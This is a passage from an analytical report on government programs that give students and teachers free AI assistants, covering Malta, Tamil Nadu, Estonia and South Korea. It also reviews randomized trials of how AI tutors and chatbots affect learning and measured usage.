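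Malta challenges the argument more directly, because people must complete a course before they get their free subscription. OpenAI's program for school systems also includes training for teachers. Politicians seem willing to support training when it produces a number they can announce, such as Malta's 32,000 completed courses. They may have less reason to support the repeated coaching visits to schools that seemed useful in Kenya. The incentive argument is more convincing if it predicts a shortage of this slow, repeated support rather than of all training.

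### What AI companies gain

A laptop manufacturer earns most of its money when it sells the laptop, while an AI company can keep earning for as long as people subscribe. The AI company therefore has a reason to offer the first months cheaply or free. National deals can also bring it users, lasting habits of using its product, data and further government contracts, though the evidence is stronger for some of these motives than for others.

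The companies are open about wanting users. In the Maltese government's launch statement, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that the partnership would "speed AI adoption" and that he hoped other countries would follow. OpenAI says it aims to turn intelligence into a "global utility," available like electricity. The comparison is commercially apt, because people pay for electricity every month and seldom give it up. Malta also gives OpenAI an example to show other governments. OpenAI had already made an agreement with Greece in September 2025, according to Quartz.

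The evidence that companies want to create habits comes mostly from the terms of their offers. Google's free year for Indian students turns into a paid subscription unless they cancel. Perplexity was trying to reach students well before its deal with Tamil Nadu. In February 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said he wanted to make its $20-a-month plan free for students in India, according to The Week's *Perplexity plans to make pro-version of AI platform free for Indian students* (2025). The state's laptop scheme then offered the company access to up to a million students in its first phase.

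FSFTN asks why the state chose Perplexity and what students are supposed to do after six months. It argues that expanding a company's market is not a government's job, and that the state should have bought computers that could run freely available AI models offline. It points to neighboring Karnataka, where a state company is building an offline chatbot trained on the state's school textbooks. Such a chatbot may be less capable than Perplexity Pro, but it would not stop working when a subscription ended.

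Malta has the same problem on a longer timescale. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* points out that after the free year the government can pay again, leave people to pay $240 a year themselves, or let them return to the free version of ChatGPT. The last option raises the question of why the state bought the paid version. No one knows yet how many people will pay to continue, because the first subscriptions do not run out until 2027.

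Collecting data is the motive with the least public evidence. Emerging Europe objects that people must log in with Malta's electronic identity system, which links their use to a national identity record. It also raises concerns about the terms on which OpenAI processes what people type. Both concerns are legitimate, but neither shows that OpenAI made the deal to obtain data. South Korea's President Lee has suggested paying people for records of their AI use, which at least implies that such records are worth something.

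Government contracts are a more concrete reward for suppliers. Microsoft, the other supplier in Malta, had introduced its Copilot assistant across the country's public service the year before, and its representative presented the free subscriptions as building on that work. In the United States, OpenAI now offers California's agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no fee per user and half-price usage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, reports that this came months after a similar deal for Anthropic's Claude. California's deal is for government staff and is not a giveaway of AI access, but it shows that suppliers will cut prices to win government customers. OpenAI also earns more as employees use the product more.

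Companies sometimes give away the same products on their own. In November 2026 OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Plus to researchers in science, mathematics and engineering at selected Indian institutions, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi. This should give a government more bargaining power, because it is offering the supplier users it already wants. A government could ask for a lower price, or for help in measuring what students learn.

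Outsiders can't judge whether governments have used that advantage. The price of Malta's deal is still secret. Press reports describe the Perplexity subscription as free to students but don't give the price, if any, that Tamil Nadu pays. Without these prices, outsiders also can't compare the subscriptions with other ways of helping students. At the retail price, a year of ChatGPT Plus costs six times as much as a year of Mindspark did when it raised test scores in Rajasthan. If Malta negotiated a discount of more than five sixths, its subscriptions would be cheaper than Mindspark, though their effect on learning would still be unknown.

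## Controlled trials of AI assistants in learning

A pupil who does homework with an AI assistant may hand in better work but learn less from it. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to test pupils with or without the assistant. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 review of research on AI in schools, concluded that current tools often improve pupils' performance while they have access, but that the gains can weaken or disappear when pupils take a test without AI. Researchers running the laptop trials rarely faced this choice, because those laptops couldn't do pupils' exercises for them.

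OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a randomized trial with more than 1,000 students, in which researchers from Bocconi University and OpenAI found that access to ChatGPT improved students' work on a real-world assignment. The students had ChatGPT while they did the assignment, so the result shows what they could produce with it, not what they had learned. A much smaller American trial by Gardella and colleagues measured both. According to the SCALE review, which Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated in November 2026, the trial's 22 student programmers did better on coding tasks with an AI assistant than with a human partner, but the advantage was gone when they repeated the tasks alone about a week later.

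How well students perform without AI matters even if they will have it at work as adults, because people who can't do a task themselves will struggle to notice when the assistant gets it wrong.

### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial that made this comparison. In the fall of 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey were randomly assigned to three groups. All of them practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions during the semester. One group used a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Another used a tutoring version of the same model, which drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group practiced without AI.

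According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than the control group, and pupils with the tutoring version solved 127 percent more. When all the pupils then took an exam without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, and the tutoring group scored about the same as the control group. The 17 percent is relative to the control group's score, so if that group had averaged 60 points, the plain-chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

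Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice sessions, getting answers from it instead of working them out. Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. A government that asked students whether free AI had helped them would therefore probably get an overly positive answer, much as Uruguay did when it asked school principals about laptops.

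This trial found that hints avoided the harm, not that they improved learning, although people often cite it as proof that AI tutoring works if the tutor withholds answers. The experiment involved only six hours of practice, so it provides little evidence of what either version would do over a school year.

Later trials make it doubtful that withholding answers is always best. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others first got encouragement and hints. The first group scored higher on the final test. Unlike the Turkish pupils, who could ask for a solution before trying, these students received feedback on answers they had already given. However, Walker and colleagues cite two other university trials in which students learned no more when they had to make an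 attempt first or when the assistant offered help without being asked. The safest conclusion is that using a plain chatbot during practice can harm learning, and that nobody yet knows how to design a tutor that reliably improves it.

### Lessons built around AI in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

In Nigeria, teachers guided pupils' use of an AI assistant. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a World Bank after-school program in Edo State. For six weeks in June and July 2024, first-year senior secondary pupils practiced English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Teachers started each session with a suggested prompt, helped pupils as they worked, offered further prompts and led a short reflection at the end.

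The pupils then took a pen-and-paper test. Those in the program scored 0.31 SD higher overall than those outside it, but the test included questions on AI and digital skills, which the comparison group had less chance to learn. The gain in English alone was 0.23 SD, which is large for six weeks and enough to move a median pupil to about the 59th percentile.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from Copilot. The comparison group did not attend the program, so it missed the extra English practice and teachers' attention as well as the AI. The same teachers might have achieved much of this gain with a textbook in the same hours. De Simone and colleagues also found that pupils who attended more sessions gained more, but keener pupils probably came more often, so this doesn't prove that a longer program would produce proportionally larger gains.

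A trial in Sierra Leone tested an AI tutor without adding lesson hours. Google's LearnLM team and the organization Fab AI worked with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's assistant, in half of their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs toward goals the teacher had set, used prepared prompts and discussed the work as a class. Walker and colleagues report that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with ordinary lessons, and that pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

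This is one of the strongest results for AI in ordinary schools, and it comes from a poor country. But pair work, clear goals and class discussion could have improved lessons without AI, and Google was testing its own product. The result is better evidence for a way of teaching with AI than for handing out the assistant. Stronger pupils also gained more, which is a warning for governments whose main aim is to help those who are behind.

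### An AI tutor that pupils rarely asked

Early trials of AI tutors raised high hopes. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reported that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much with a tutor made for their course as they did in a well-taught class, as measured by an immediate test. In Ghana, pupils who used a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp twice a week at school gained about 0.36 SD. In both trials, the session consisted of working with the tutor. If a school only makes a tutor available, the benefit depends on whether pupils choose to ask it for help.

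*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial that ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, one or two of the three grades were randomly assigned to use Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gave hints and asked questions but did not supply answers. Pupils who were behind in mathematics used them in their existing daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

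Being assigned to the program raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and a full year of participation raised them by an estimated 0.14 SD. That is a worthwhile result at about $15 per pupil per year. But Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains were similar to others' estimates for Khan Academy without AI, so the exercises could account for the whole gain.

The way pupils used the tutor may explain why it added so little. Although 96 percent tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

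A companion trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) directly tested the AI tutor's contribution. For one class, 6,997 pupils at 20 schools used the same practice software, either with or without an AI tutor. The tutor made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but they practiced more slowly and finished fewer questions. About a week later, the estimated benefit was small and could have been due to chance. A single lesson is a weak test of a tutor, but together the two trials give little reason to think that Khanmigo added much to the exercises.

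Younger children used AI even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. When children had set time for the platform but worked on their own, nearly half never used it, and the others averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week. Adding an adult whose job was to keep children engaged increased use by 1 to 4 minutes a week but did not improve their reading.

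Low use may depend partly on design. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a mathematics tutor called Goblins that was available to 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. Pupils could speak to a cartoon version of their own teacher in several languages, and teachers chose the problems. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week over the year and scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Pupils were not randomly assigned, so the difference may only show that diligent pupils do more problems. The level of use is more informative, though even with Goblins only 6 percent of pupils spent half an hour a week on the tutor.

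### Trials of access alone

Trials that simply offered an assistant to students at universities or in online courses are more like a national giveaway than any of these programs. The largest such campus trial took place at the University of Maryland, where the provost wanted to test a new AI assistant before giving it to all 40,000 students, a precaution few governments have taken.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a fall 2025 trial with 30 professors and 2,379 students. Fifteen professors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course websites, and the other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the professors had selected. Where professors taught the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough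 to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD. When similar courses were also included, grades fell by 0.29 SD, though this result is less certain. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not gone to college.

But hardly anyone used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students who had access opened it even once, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the assistant had affected only its users, the loss for each of them would have to be:

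−0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

A loss that large would move a median student to the bottom 1 percent, which is not believable for a tool that many users tried only once. Access may also have affected students who never opened the assistant. Liu and colleagues stress the wider AI environment, and a professor who adds an official chatbot may lead students to think that using ChatGPT for coursework is acceptable. A simpler explanation is that the two groups of professors differed by chance. Each group had only 15, and a professor who grades strictly or sets few online quizzes affects every student in the class. The trial is therefore weak evidence that access harms learning, but good evidence that an assistant on a course website can go almost unused.

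An earlier trial found nearly the same level of use. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) reports on 5,831 students in a free online coding course. In week 4, a randomly chosen group of 3,581 received access to GPT-4 and an email announcing it. Only 14.2 percent of this group used it before the midterm exam. The offer reduced engagement with the course, although the paper estimates that it improved exam results for students who used GPT-4. That estimate is uncertain because the exam was optional and fewer than half of the students took it.

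A Chilean experiment tested encouragement to use AI separately from advice on how to use it. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a study assistant for an econometrics course (statistics for economists) and offered it to the whole class in the second half of 2025. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three messages encouraging them to use it. The messages raised the share of users by 11 percentage points from 51 percent, but grades rose by only 0.05 SD, which could easily be chance. Before the final exam, about half of the students, again chosen at random, received three emails that told them to ask for step-by-step reasoning, have the assistant set practice questions and check the assistant's answers. Their grades were 0.22 SD higher, and their pass rate was 13 percentage points higher.

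Gallegos concludes that guidance helps and greater adoption does not. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The 95 percent confidence interval for the encouragement runs from −0.17 to +0.28 SD, so it includes a gain as large as the one from guidance. The encouragement also added few users. If each new user had gained 0.22 SD, the average effect of the encouragement would have been 0.11 × 0.22, or about 0.02 SD, which is too small for a trial of around 300 students to detect. Some of the advice, such as doing practice questions, might also have helped students who ignored the assistant.

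Still, three emails cost almost nothing, so even a much smaller gain would justify sending them. The Chilean trial also suggests that a giveaway might add little to such students' access. At the end of the semester, 95 percent of the control group already used some other AI tool for studying, and the emails did not change that.

### What students do with the time they save

Plain access has improved learning in some laboratory trials. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision. Those who could use ordinary AI tools scored higher on a knowledge test they then took without AI, by 0.27 SD in the July version of the paper. A smaller gain remained a week later, mainly among students who had asked the AI to explain things, and it faded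 among those who had the AI write for them.

The students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information. This was possible because they had to stay for the full session even if they finished writing sooner, whereas at home they could have stopped. In a Brazilian trial by Barcaui (2025), 85 business students prepared a presentation in their own time, with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group reported 3.2 hours of preparation and the other group 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the group without ChatGPT scored higher. The two trials differ in other ways, but they suggest that AI is more likely to improve learning if students spend the time it saves on learning.

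*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) reports an experiment in which some of 572 students were given AI to study a new topic, and all were then tested without it. Access to AI had no average effect on exam scores. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. Those who pasted the questions into the chatbot attempted more of them but did worse on the exam. Women with high grades did this least and seemed to benefit most from a version with guidance, while the effects for men and for students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Students chose whether to paste in questions, so the lower exam scores may only reflect weaker students doing it more often. But if the pattern is real, giving everyone the same assistant could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

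### AI for tutors and teachers

AI can also help the person teaching. Tutor CoPilot gives human tutors suggestions during online mathematics sessions, and the tutors decide whether to use them. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it for two months with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils at American schools in poor areas. The pupils never saw the AI, so they could not copy from it. According to Oreopoulos and Low, pupils whose tutors had the suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gains were largest where tutors had the least experience.

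Google and the education company Eedi tried a related method in British schools. The AI wrote messages to pupils, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. In the trial, 165 pupils learned at least as much from the checked AI messages as from human tutors alone. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* treats both trials as evidence that AI can help within live tutoring. Both methods require paid tutors, so they cost far more than a free subscription.

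Giving teachers a general assistant has been less successful. In a trial in Turkey with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave some of the teachers a GPT-4o chatbot for a semester to plan lessons, write tests and give feedback. Average exam scores did not change, but pupils became less motivated and less confident, and scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. The teachers mostly had the chatbot write teaching materials and used them with few changes, which seems to be the same mistake pupils make when they let AI write their essays.

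Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, summarized the updated SCALE review for the education news site Chalkbeat as showing clearer benefits for teachers than for students. The review supports that summary if "benefits for teachers" means easier work. In a trial in England, science teachers with ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 25 fewer minutes a week preparing lessons, or 31 percent less time, with no visible loss of quality. At an American university, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions wrote nearly twice as much feedback in the same time. Their students revised their essays better but did no better on a later test.

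In Turkey, pupils' motivation fell when their teachers used AI, even though nobody had told the pupils about it, so advising teachers to hide their AI use would not have helped. A ministry that gives teachers AI can reasonably hope to save them some time. To improve learning, it would need to know what teachers do with that time and whether they check what the AI writes.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more promising when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but neither use improves learning consistently. They count 52 rigorous papers, up from 20 in March. Of these, 42 cover tools for students and 12 cover tools for educators, with some covering both. Most of the new student trials took place at universities, and science and computer science were the most common subjects. The evidence is therefore thinnest for school pupils, who still have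 the most basic knowledge to learn.

### Whether a better model would change the results

Most of these trials used models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that companies have since replaced with more capable ones. Some earlier European trials used GPT-3.5, which was weaker still. In one of them, 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied short texts. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot, although pupils preferred the chatbot.

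Better models make fewer mistakes and explain more clearly, which should help students who want to understand something. Results for plain chatbots seem to have improved over time. Walker and colleagues contrast the harm in earlier trials with two trials from 2026 in which American undergraduates learned more with general-purpose AI. This could be because the models were better, or because the students were older and were studying new material instead of practicing for a mathematics exam. In one of the two 2026 trials, Anand and Idan (2026) found that students who were better at questioning and checking AI gained more from it.

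Better models also make it easier to avoid learning. A pupil who copied homework from GPT-4 risked handing in errors, so they had a reason to read the answer critically. That reason weakens as the answers improve. In a small Canadian trial, beginners who had ChatGPT write complete programs did well on the task but often didn't understand the code, a problem that even an error-free model would not have solved.

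So better models probably increase both the benefits of guided use and the harm from unguided use. This is a judgment, since none of the trials described here randomly gave some students a better model than others. A better tutor also does little for pupils who don't use it. In response to low use, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically when a pupil starts an exercise, beginning in January 2026, and later redesigned the site so that the tutor is active throughout practice. The Tennessee trial ended before that redesign reached schools, so it can't show whether a more active tutor would help.

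### Effects that take years to appear

Most favorable results come from tests that students took within a week of using AI. The Tennessee trial lasted two years, but its pupils were still using the program when they were tested. Walker and colleagues say the research does not yet show whether AI can produce long-term gains. Harm could also build up slowly if pupils skip a little practice each week and the gaps only matter in later courses.

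Two studies without random assignment suggest that this is happening. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) used records from ALEKS, a math practice platform. Some of its problems are text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and others involve graphs, which were harder to copy. After the release of ChatGPT, older students spent less time on the text problems when nobody was supervising them. On supervised tests, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would lower the share of students who get a problem right from 75 percent to about 69 percent, for example. Because the study compares types of problem instead of AI users with non-users, it largely avoids the objection that weaker students are more likely to use AI.

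The other study found much larger losses. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. They compared changes in pupils' results after they began using AI with changes among pupils who had not yet started. Homework scores rose by 18 percent and pupils finished the work 30 percent faster, but scores on monthly exams without AI fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores fell by 18 percent on the high school entrance exam and by 24 percent on the university entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

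The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI was doing the work. Users who spent about as long on homework as pupils without AI lost little. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*, pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 percent.

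These figures probably overstate AI's effect on the average pupil. Pupils chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and a pupil who has lost interest in school may both turn to AI and do worse in exams. The study accounts for fixed differences between pupils, but not for a loss of interest that coincides with starting to use AI. Even so, the combination of better homework, less time and worse exam results is what we would expect if pupils were copying, and it matches the Turkish trial.

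If even a quarter of the estimated loss is real, it matters more for policy than most of the gains from small trials. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* similarly argues that the effects of uncontrolled AI use could far outweigh the gains from carefully designed programs. The pupils in China got AI without a government program, and free government subscriptions could add to such losses only among those who would otherwise have used AI less.

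## What national AI programs have shown so far

No government has yet published a trial of its own AI giveaway, so most of the evidence on these programs comes from figures that ministries and suppliers collect. Some count the people who have an account or could open one, and others track who logs in and how often, but hardly anyone has measured learning.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

Before South Korea planned a free chatbot for every resident, it tried AI digital textbooks. In January 2023, under President Yoon Suk Yeol, the education ministry announced that schools would start using them in 2025. The textbooks were closer to Mindspark than to ChatGPT, because they were supposed to adapt lessons to each pupil. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, reports that the first ones covered English and mathematics in grades 3 and 4, and English, mathematics and computer science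 in middle and high schools.

The ministry introduced the textbooks in a hurry. Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program* summarizes the findings that the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published in December 2025. The ministry decided on the textbooks in seven internal meetings. It then held 22 meetings and forums about the plan, but it never asked pupils, parents or teachers whether they wanted the textbooks, when to introduce them or whether to make them compulsory. It opened the approval process to publishers in August 2023 but did not give them key technical standards until that December, so they had to redesign systems they had already started to build. It also ran no pilot before the launch.

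The ministry told publishers in October 2023 that every school would have to adopt the textbooks, and was still preparing for this in November 2024. In January 2025, with opposition growing in the National Assembly and the school year due to start in March, it let each school decide. By August, Choi reports, around 30 percent of schools had adopted them.

The auditors found that, at schools that had chosen the textbooks, an average of 8.1 percent of pupils used them on more than ten days from March to the end of May 2025, and 60 percent never logged in. That period had about 60 school days, so a pupil who opened the textbook once a week would have passed ten days. In first-year high school English, almost 73 percent of pupils never logged in.

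These figures measure use, not learning, but they limit how much pupils can have learned. Suppose the 8.1 percent had gained as much in mathematics as pupils in Rajasthan gained from Mindspark, and the rest had gained nothing. The effect of the offer would have been:

0.081 × 0.22 ≈ 0.02 SD

Even this is generous, because the Rajasthan pupils used their software far more often.

The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at schools with the textbooks. Only 14.5 percent were still using them, and in high schools only 5.4 percent. The most common reason for not using them, given by 53 percent, was that they were just a digital version of the printed textbook and offered no great benefit. Unlike Peru's laptops, which had almost nothing to do with the curriculum, the Korean textbooks followed it closely, but most of these teachers saw no reason to switch from paper.

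The survey took place in late July, when publishers were already protesting a bill to take away the textbooks' official status. Some teachers may have given up on the textbooks because they expected them to disappear. The login records are better evidence because they come from earlier in the year and don't depend on anyone's opinion.

The government allocated at least 533.3 billion won ($385 million) to the project in 2024, and publishers put their own investment at about 800 billion won. If the two sums don't overlap, they come to about 1.3 trillion won. According to the audit, subscriptions would have cost an estimated 2.8 trillion won over four years, rising from 336 billion won in 2025 to more than 1 trillion won in 2028. The ministry told regional education offices, without consulting them first, that it expected them to pay the fees out of their general grants.

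### How much the change of president mattered

A majority in parliament already opposed the previous president's textbook project before Lee Jae Myung of the Democratic Party became president in June 2025. The National Assembly had passed an earlier bill against the textbooks in 2024, but the acting president at the time vetoed it. On 4 August 2025, Lee's party passed an updated bill without the support of other parties, and Lee did not veto it.

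The new law limits the definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books. Schools may still use the AI versions as supplementary material, but they have lost the funding for subscriptions. A computer science teacher told The Korea Herald that it was now "almost impossible" to use them in class.

Lee's government can't have caused the low use, because the auditors' records end before he took office. The political dispute may have contributed, though. In March 2025 teachers knew that parliament had already voted once to demote the textbooks, so they had little reason to rebuild their lessons around them. We can't tell how much of the low use came from this uncertainty and how much from the textbooks themselves.

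In Tamil Nadu, by contrast, new governments kept laptop schemes going because families wanted the laptops. Few Korean families would have missed a textbook their child had never opened. The auditors have asked the education ministry to pilot new kinds of textbook, set technical standards before it invites publishers to apply, and consult regional offices about the cost.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia, which started its program in the same year, prepared teachers first. The program, AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), is named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and internet access to Estonian schools in the 1990s. The pilot year included all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers, according to *AI Leap*, a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants.

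AI Leap gave pupils little new access to AI, because most already had it. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article by AI Leap manager Piret Oppi in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that 90 percent of upper secondary pupils in a survey in early 2024 had already used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47 percent of teachers said they had never used AI in their work. The program aimed to replace the way pupils were already using AI, and Ivo Visak, who runs it, calls its app a guided alternative to commercial AI models.

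The app runs on ChatGPT Edu, but researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make it behave like a tutor. If a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, it asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. If a pupil asks about the chemical properties of metals, it asks what they already know or whether they can name a metal that reacts with something, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. Educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for the app's behavior, such as whether it prompts pupils to notice their own mistakes and explain their reasoning, and the developers adjust it when it doesn't meet them. It keeps its answers brief and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

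Thian, in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, reports that Estonian law also treats pupils' chats with the app as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the pupil's explicit consent. This privacy may encourage pupils to ask questions that would embarrass them in class, but teachers can't easily find out whether a pupil is thinking through a problem or trying to get the answer out of the app. Mindspark's dashboard, by contrast, gave teachers in Rajasthan at least a basic view of their pupils' progress.

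From August 2025, teachers had free premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. AI Leap trains two lead teachers in each school to run study circles, where colleagues try out ways of using AI in their own subjects. The circles meet once or twice a month (Euronews, 2026). Visak told Thian that what teachers learn in top-down training disappears as soon as they are back in the classroom. The circles resemble the regular support that Kenyan tutors gave teachers, but the advice comes from colleagues, who may be learning about AI themselves.

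Estonian pupils were originally due to start in the autumn of 2025, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), but schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until parliament changed the law that December. Pupils got the app in late January 2026.

The pilot year had a budget of €4 million, or about €160 for each eligible pupil and teacher. Half came from the education ministry and half from private partners such as the telecom company Telia. A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240 at retail, without the study circles that the pilot also provided.

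### The first year in Estonia

OpenAI's figures make it look as though nearly everyone used the program. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, which is about the number of pupils who were eligible. According to Apolitical, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts by March, and just under half of these used the app each week. As shares of all eligible pupils, the two figures are:

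accounts: 7,700 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 39 percent
weekly use: a little under 0.5 × 39, or about 19 percent

More pupils may have joined by May, but OpenAI seems to use "reach" to mean access. The difference is large enough to change any estimate of how much the program could affect learning.

Weekly use of 19 percent after two months is still better than what the Korean auditors found, though the measures differ. It is also much higher than the share of Maryland students who ever opened the assistant on their course websites. Some pupils may try a new app for a few weeks and then stop, so figures from the second school year would be more informative.

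Pupils also have an obvious reason to use the ordinary version of ChatGPT instead, since it will write the essay about Greek gods for them. About 900 pupils tested the app before its release and reportedly liked being asked questions, but pupils in a test may be more patient than pupils with homework due in an hour. Without knowing how much pupils use other chatbots, we can't tell whether the app has replaced any unguided use or only added to it.

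Use among teachers grew faster. By March, 71 percent had activated their premium accounts, up from 59 percent in December, and weekly users had risen from 1,456 to 3,523. These figures don't quite match, because 71 percent of 4,900 teachers is about 3,480, fewer than the number of weekly users. The two counts may use different totals, or teachers who use both ChatGPT and Gemini may be counted twice. Either way, most teachers seem to be using AI.

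In a spring survey by the program, 95 percent of nearly 800 teachers said they had used AI at work. Teachers who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than others. More importantly, Oppi writes that using AI often doesn't make teachers ready to teach with it, and that they have to rethink their assignments, feedback and assessment.

Schools also differed a great deal. A participant in AI Leap's student program visited five schools between February and April and interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), the participant calls the gap between schools the biggest surprise. In some schools, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are too few to represent the whole country, but such problems would help explain why most pupils had no account by March.

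Other pupils wanted clearer guidance. In *Students expect clear rules for using AI*, Jezierski writes that uncertainty was the biggest concern in discussions with 950 pupils at 18 schools between March and May 2026. Their teachers had started meeting in study circles several months earlier, so some of what the teachers were working out had apparently not yet reached pupils.

### Expansion before results

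None of these figures measure learning. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomized trial to measure it. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* says the trial will last 12 months and include roughly 20,000 upper secondary pupils. The researchers plan to combine standardized tests with pupils' chat logs and to track motivation, persistence and study habits. They expected to have findings by the end of 2026, but do not appear to have published any by early December.

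The trial could provide the best evidence so far on a national AI program, but it may be hard to find a comparison group without the app because all pupils could get it from January. OpenAI is also helping to evaluate its own product, which could bias the results, although the involvement of two universities and a promise to publish the findings reduce that concern.

The government expanded AI Leap to vocational schools and basic schools, which teach pupils up to grade 9, on 1 September 2026 without waiting for the results. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that basic school pupils don't get the app yet and that the program is concentrating on training their teachers. Some people find this too cautious. Visak acknowledges that these pupils already use AI "massively," so withholding the app does not stop them from using chatbots.

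For vocational schools, the program started by training school leaders in September and planned monthly seminars from November for the people who run study circles. Visak says AI Leap left these schools out of the first year partly because they were changing their curriculum and partly because it was unsure how much it could manage. The planned number of pupils has also fallen. In March 2025, Eurydice reported that 38,000 more pupils would join the original 20,000 in 2026, which would make 58,000. By May 2026, Euronews gave a total of 48,000 over two years.

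AI Leap also commissioned an outside review of its risks from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which finished it in June 2026. According to AI Leap, the reviewers identified 12 risks, including less honest assessment, weaker relationships between teachers and pupils, and more work for teachers who are already tired of change. They also warned that a supplier could raise its prices and strain the state budget, and that a domestic replacement might be less capable and less secure. The review doesn't measure how often any of these problems occur. It started in the same month that pupils got the app, too late to influence the decision to launch.

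### What other countries count

Other members of OpenAI's Education for Countries program have published less. In Kazakhstan, the number of educators active in the first month was only about half the number who had completed the training, and the active ones sent one or two prompts per working day on average. OpenAI also reports that nine in ten of the educators surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work. These figures cover educators' use and opinions but don't measure what their pupils learned.

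A million students have "engaged" with Jordan's assistant, Siraj, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often they use it, so many may have tried it only once. For Greece, OpenAI's May update describes only a program for start-ups, which chose 21 companies from 240 applications. These figures don't measure access, use or learning in schools. Malta publishes how many people complete its course and receive a subscription, but not how many go on to use the subscription.

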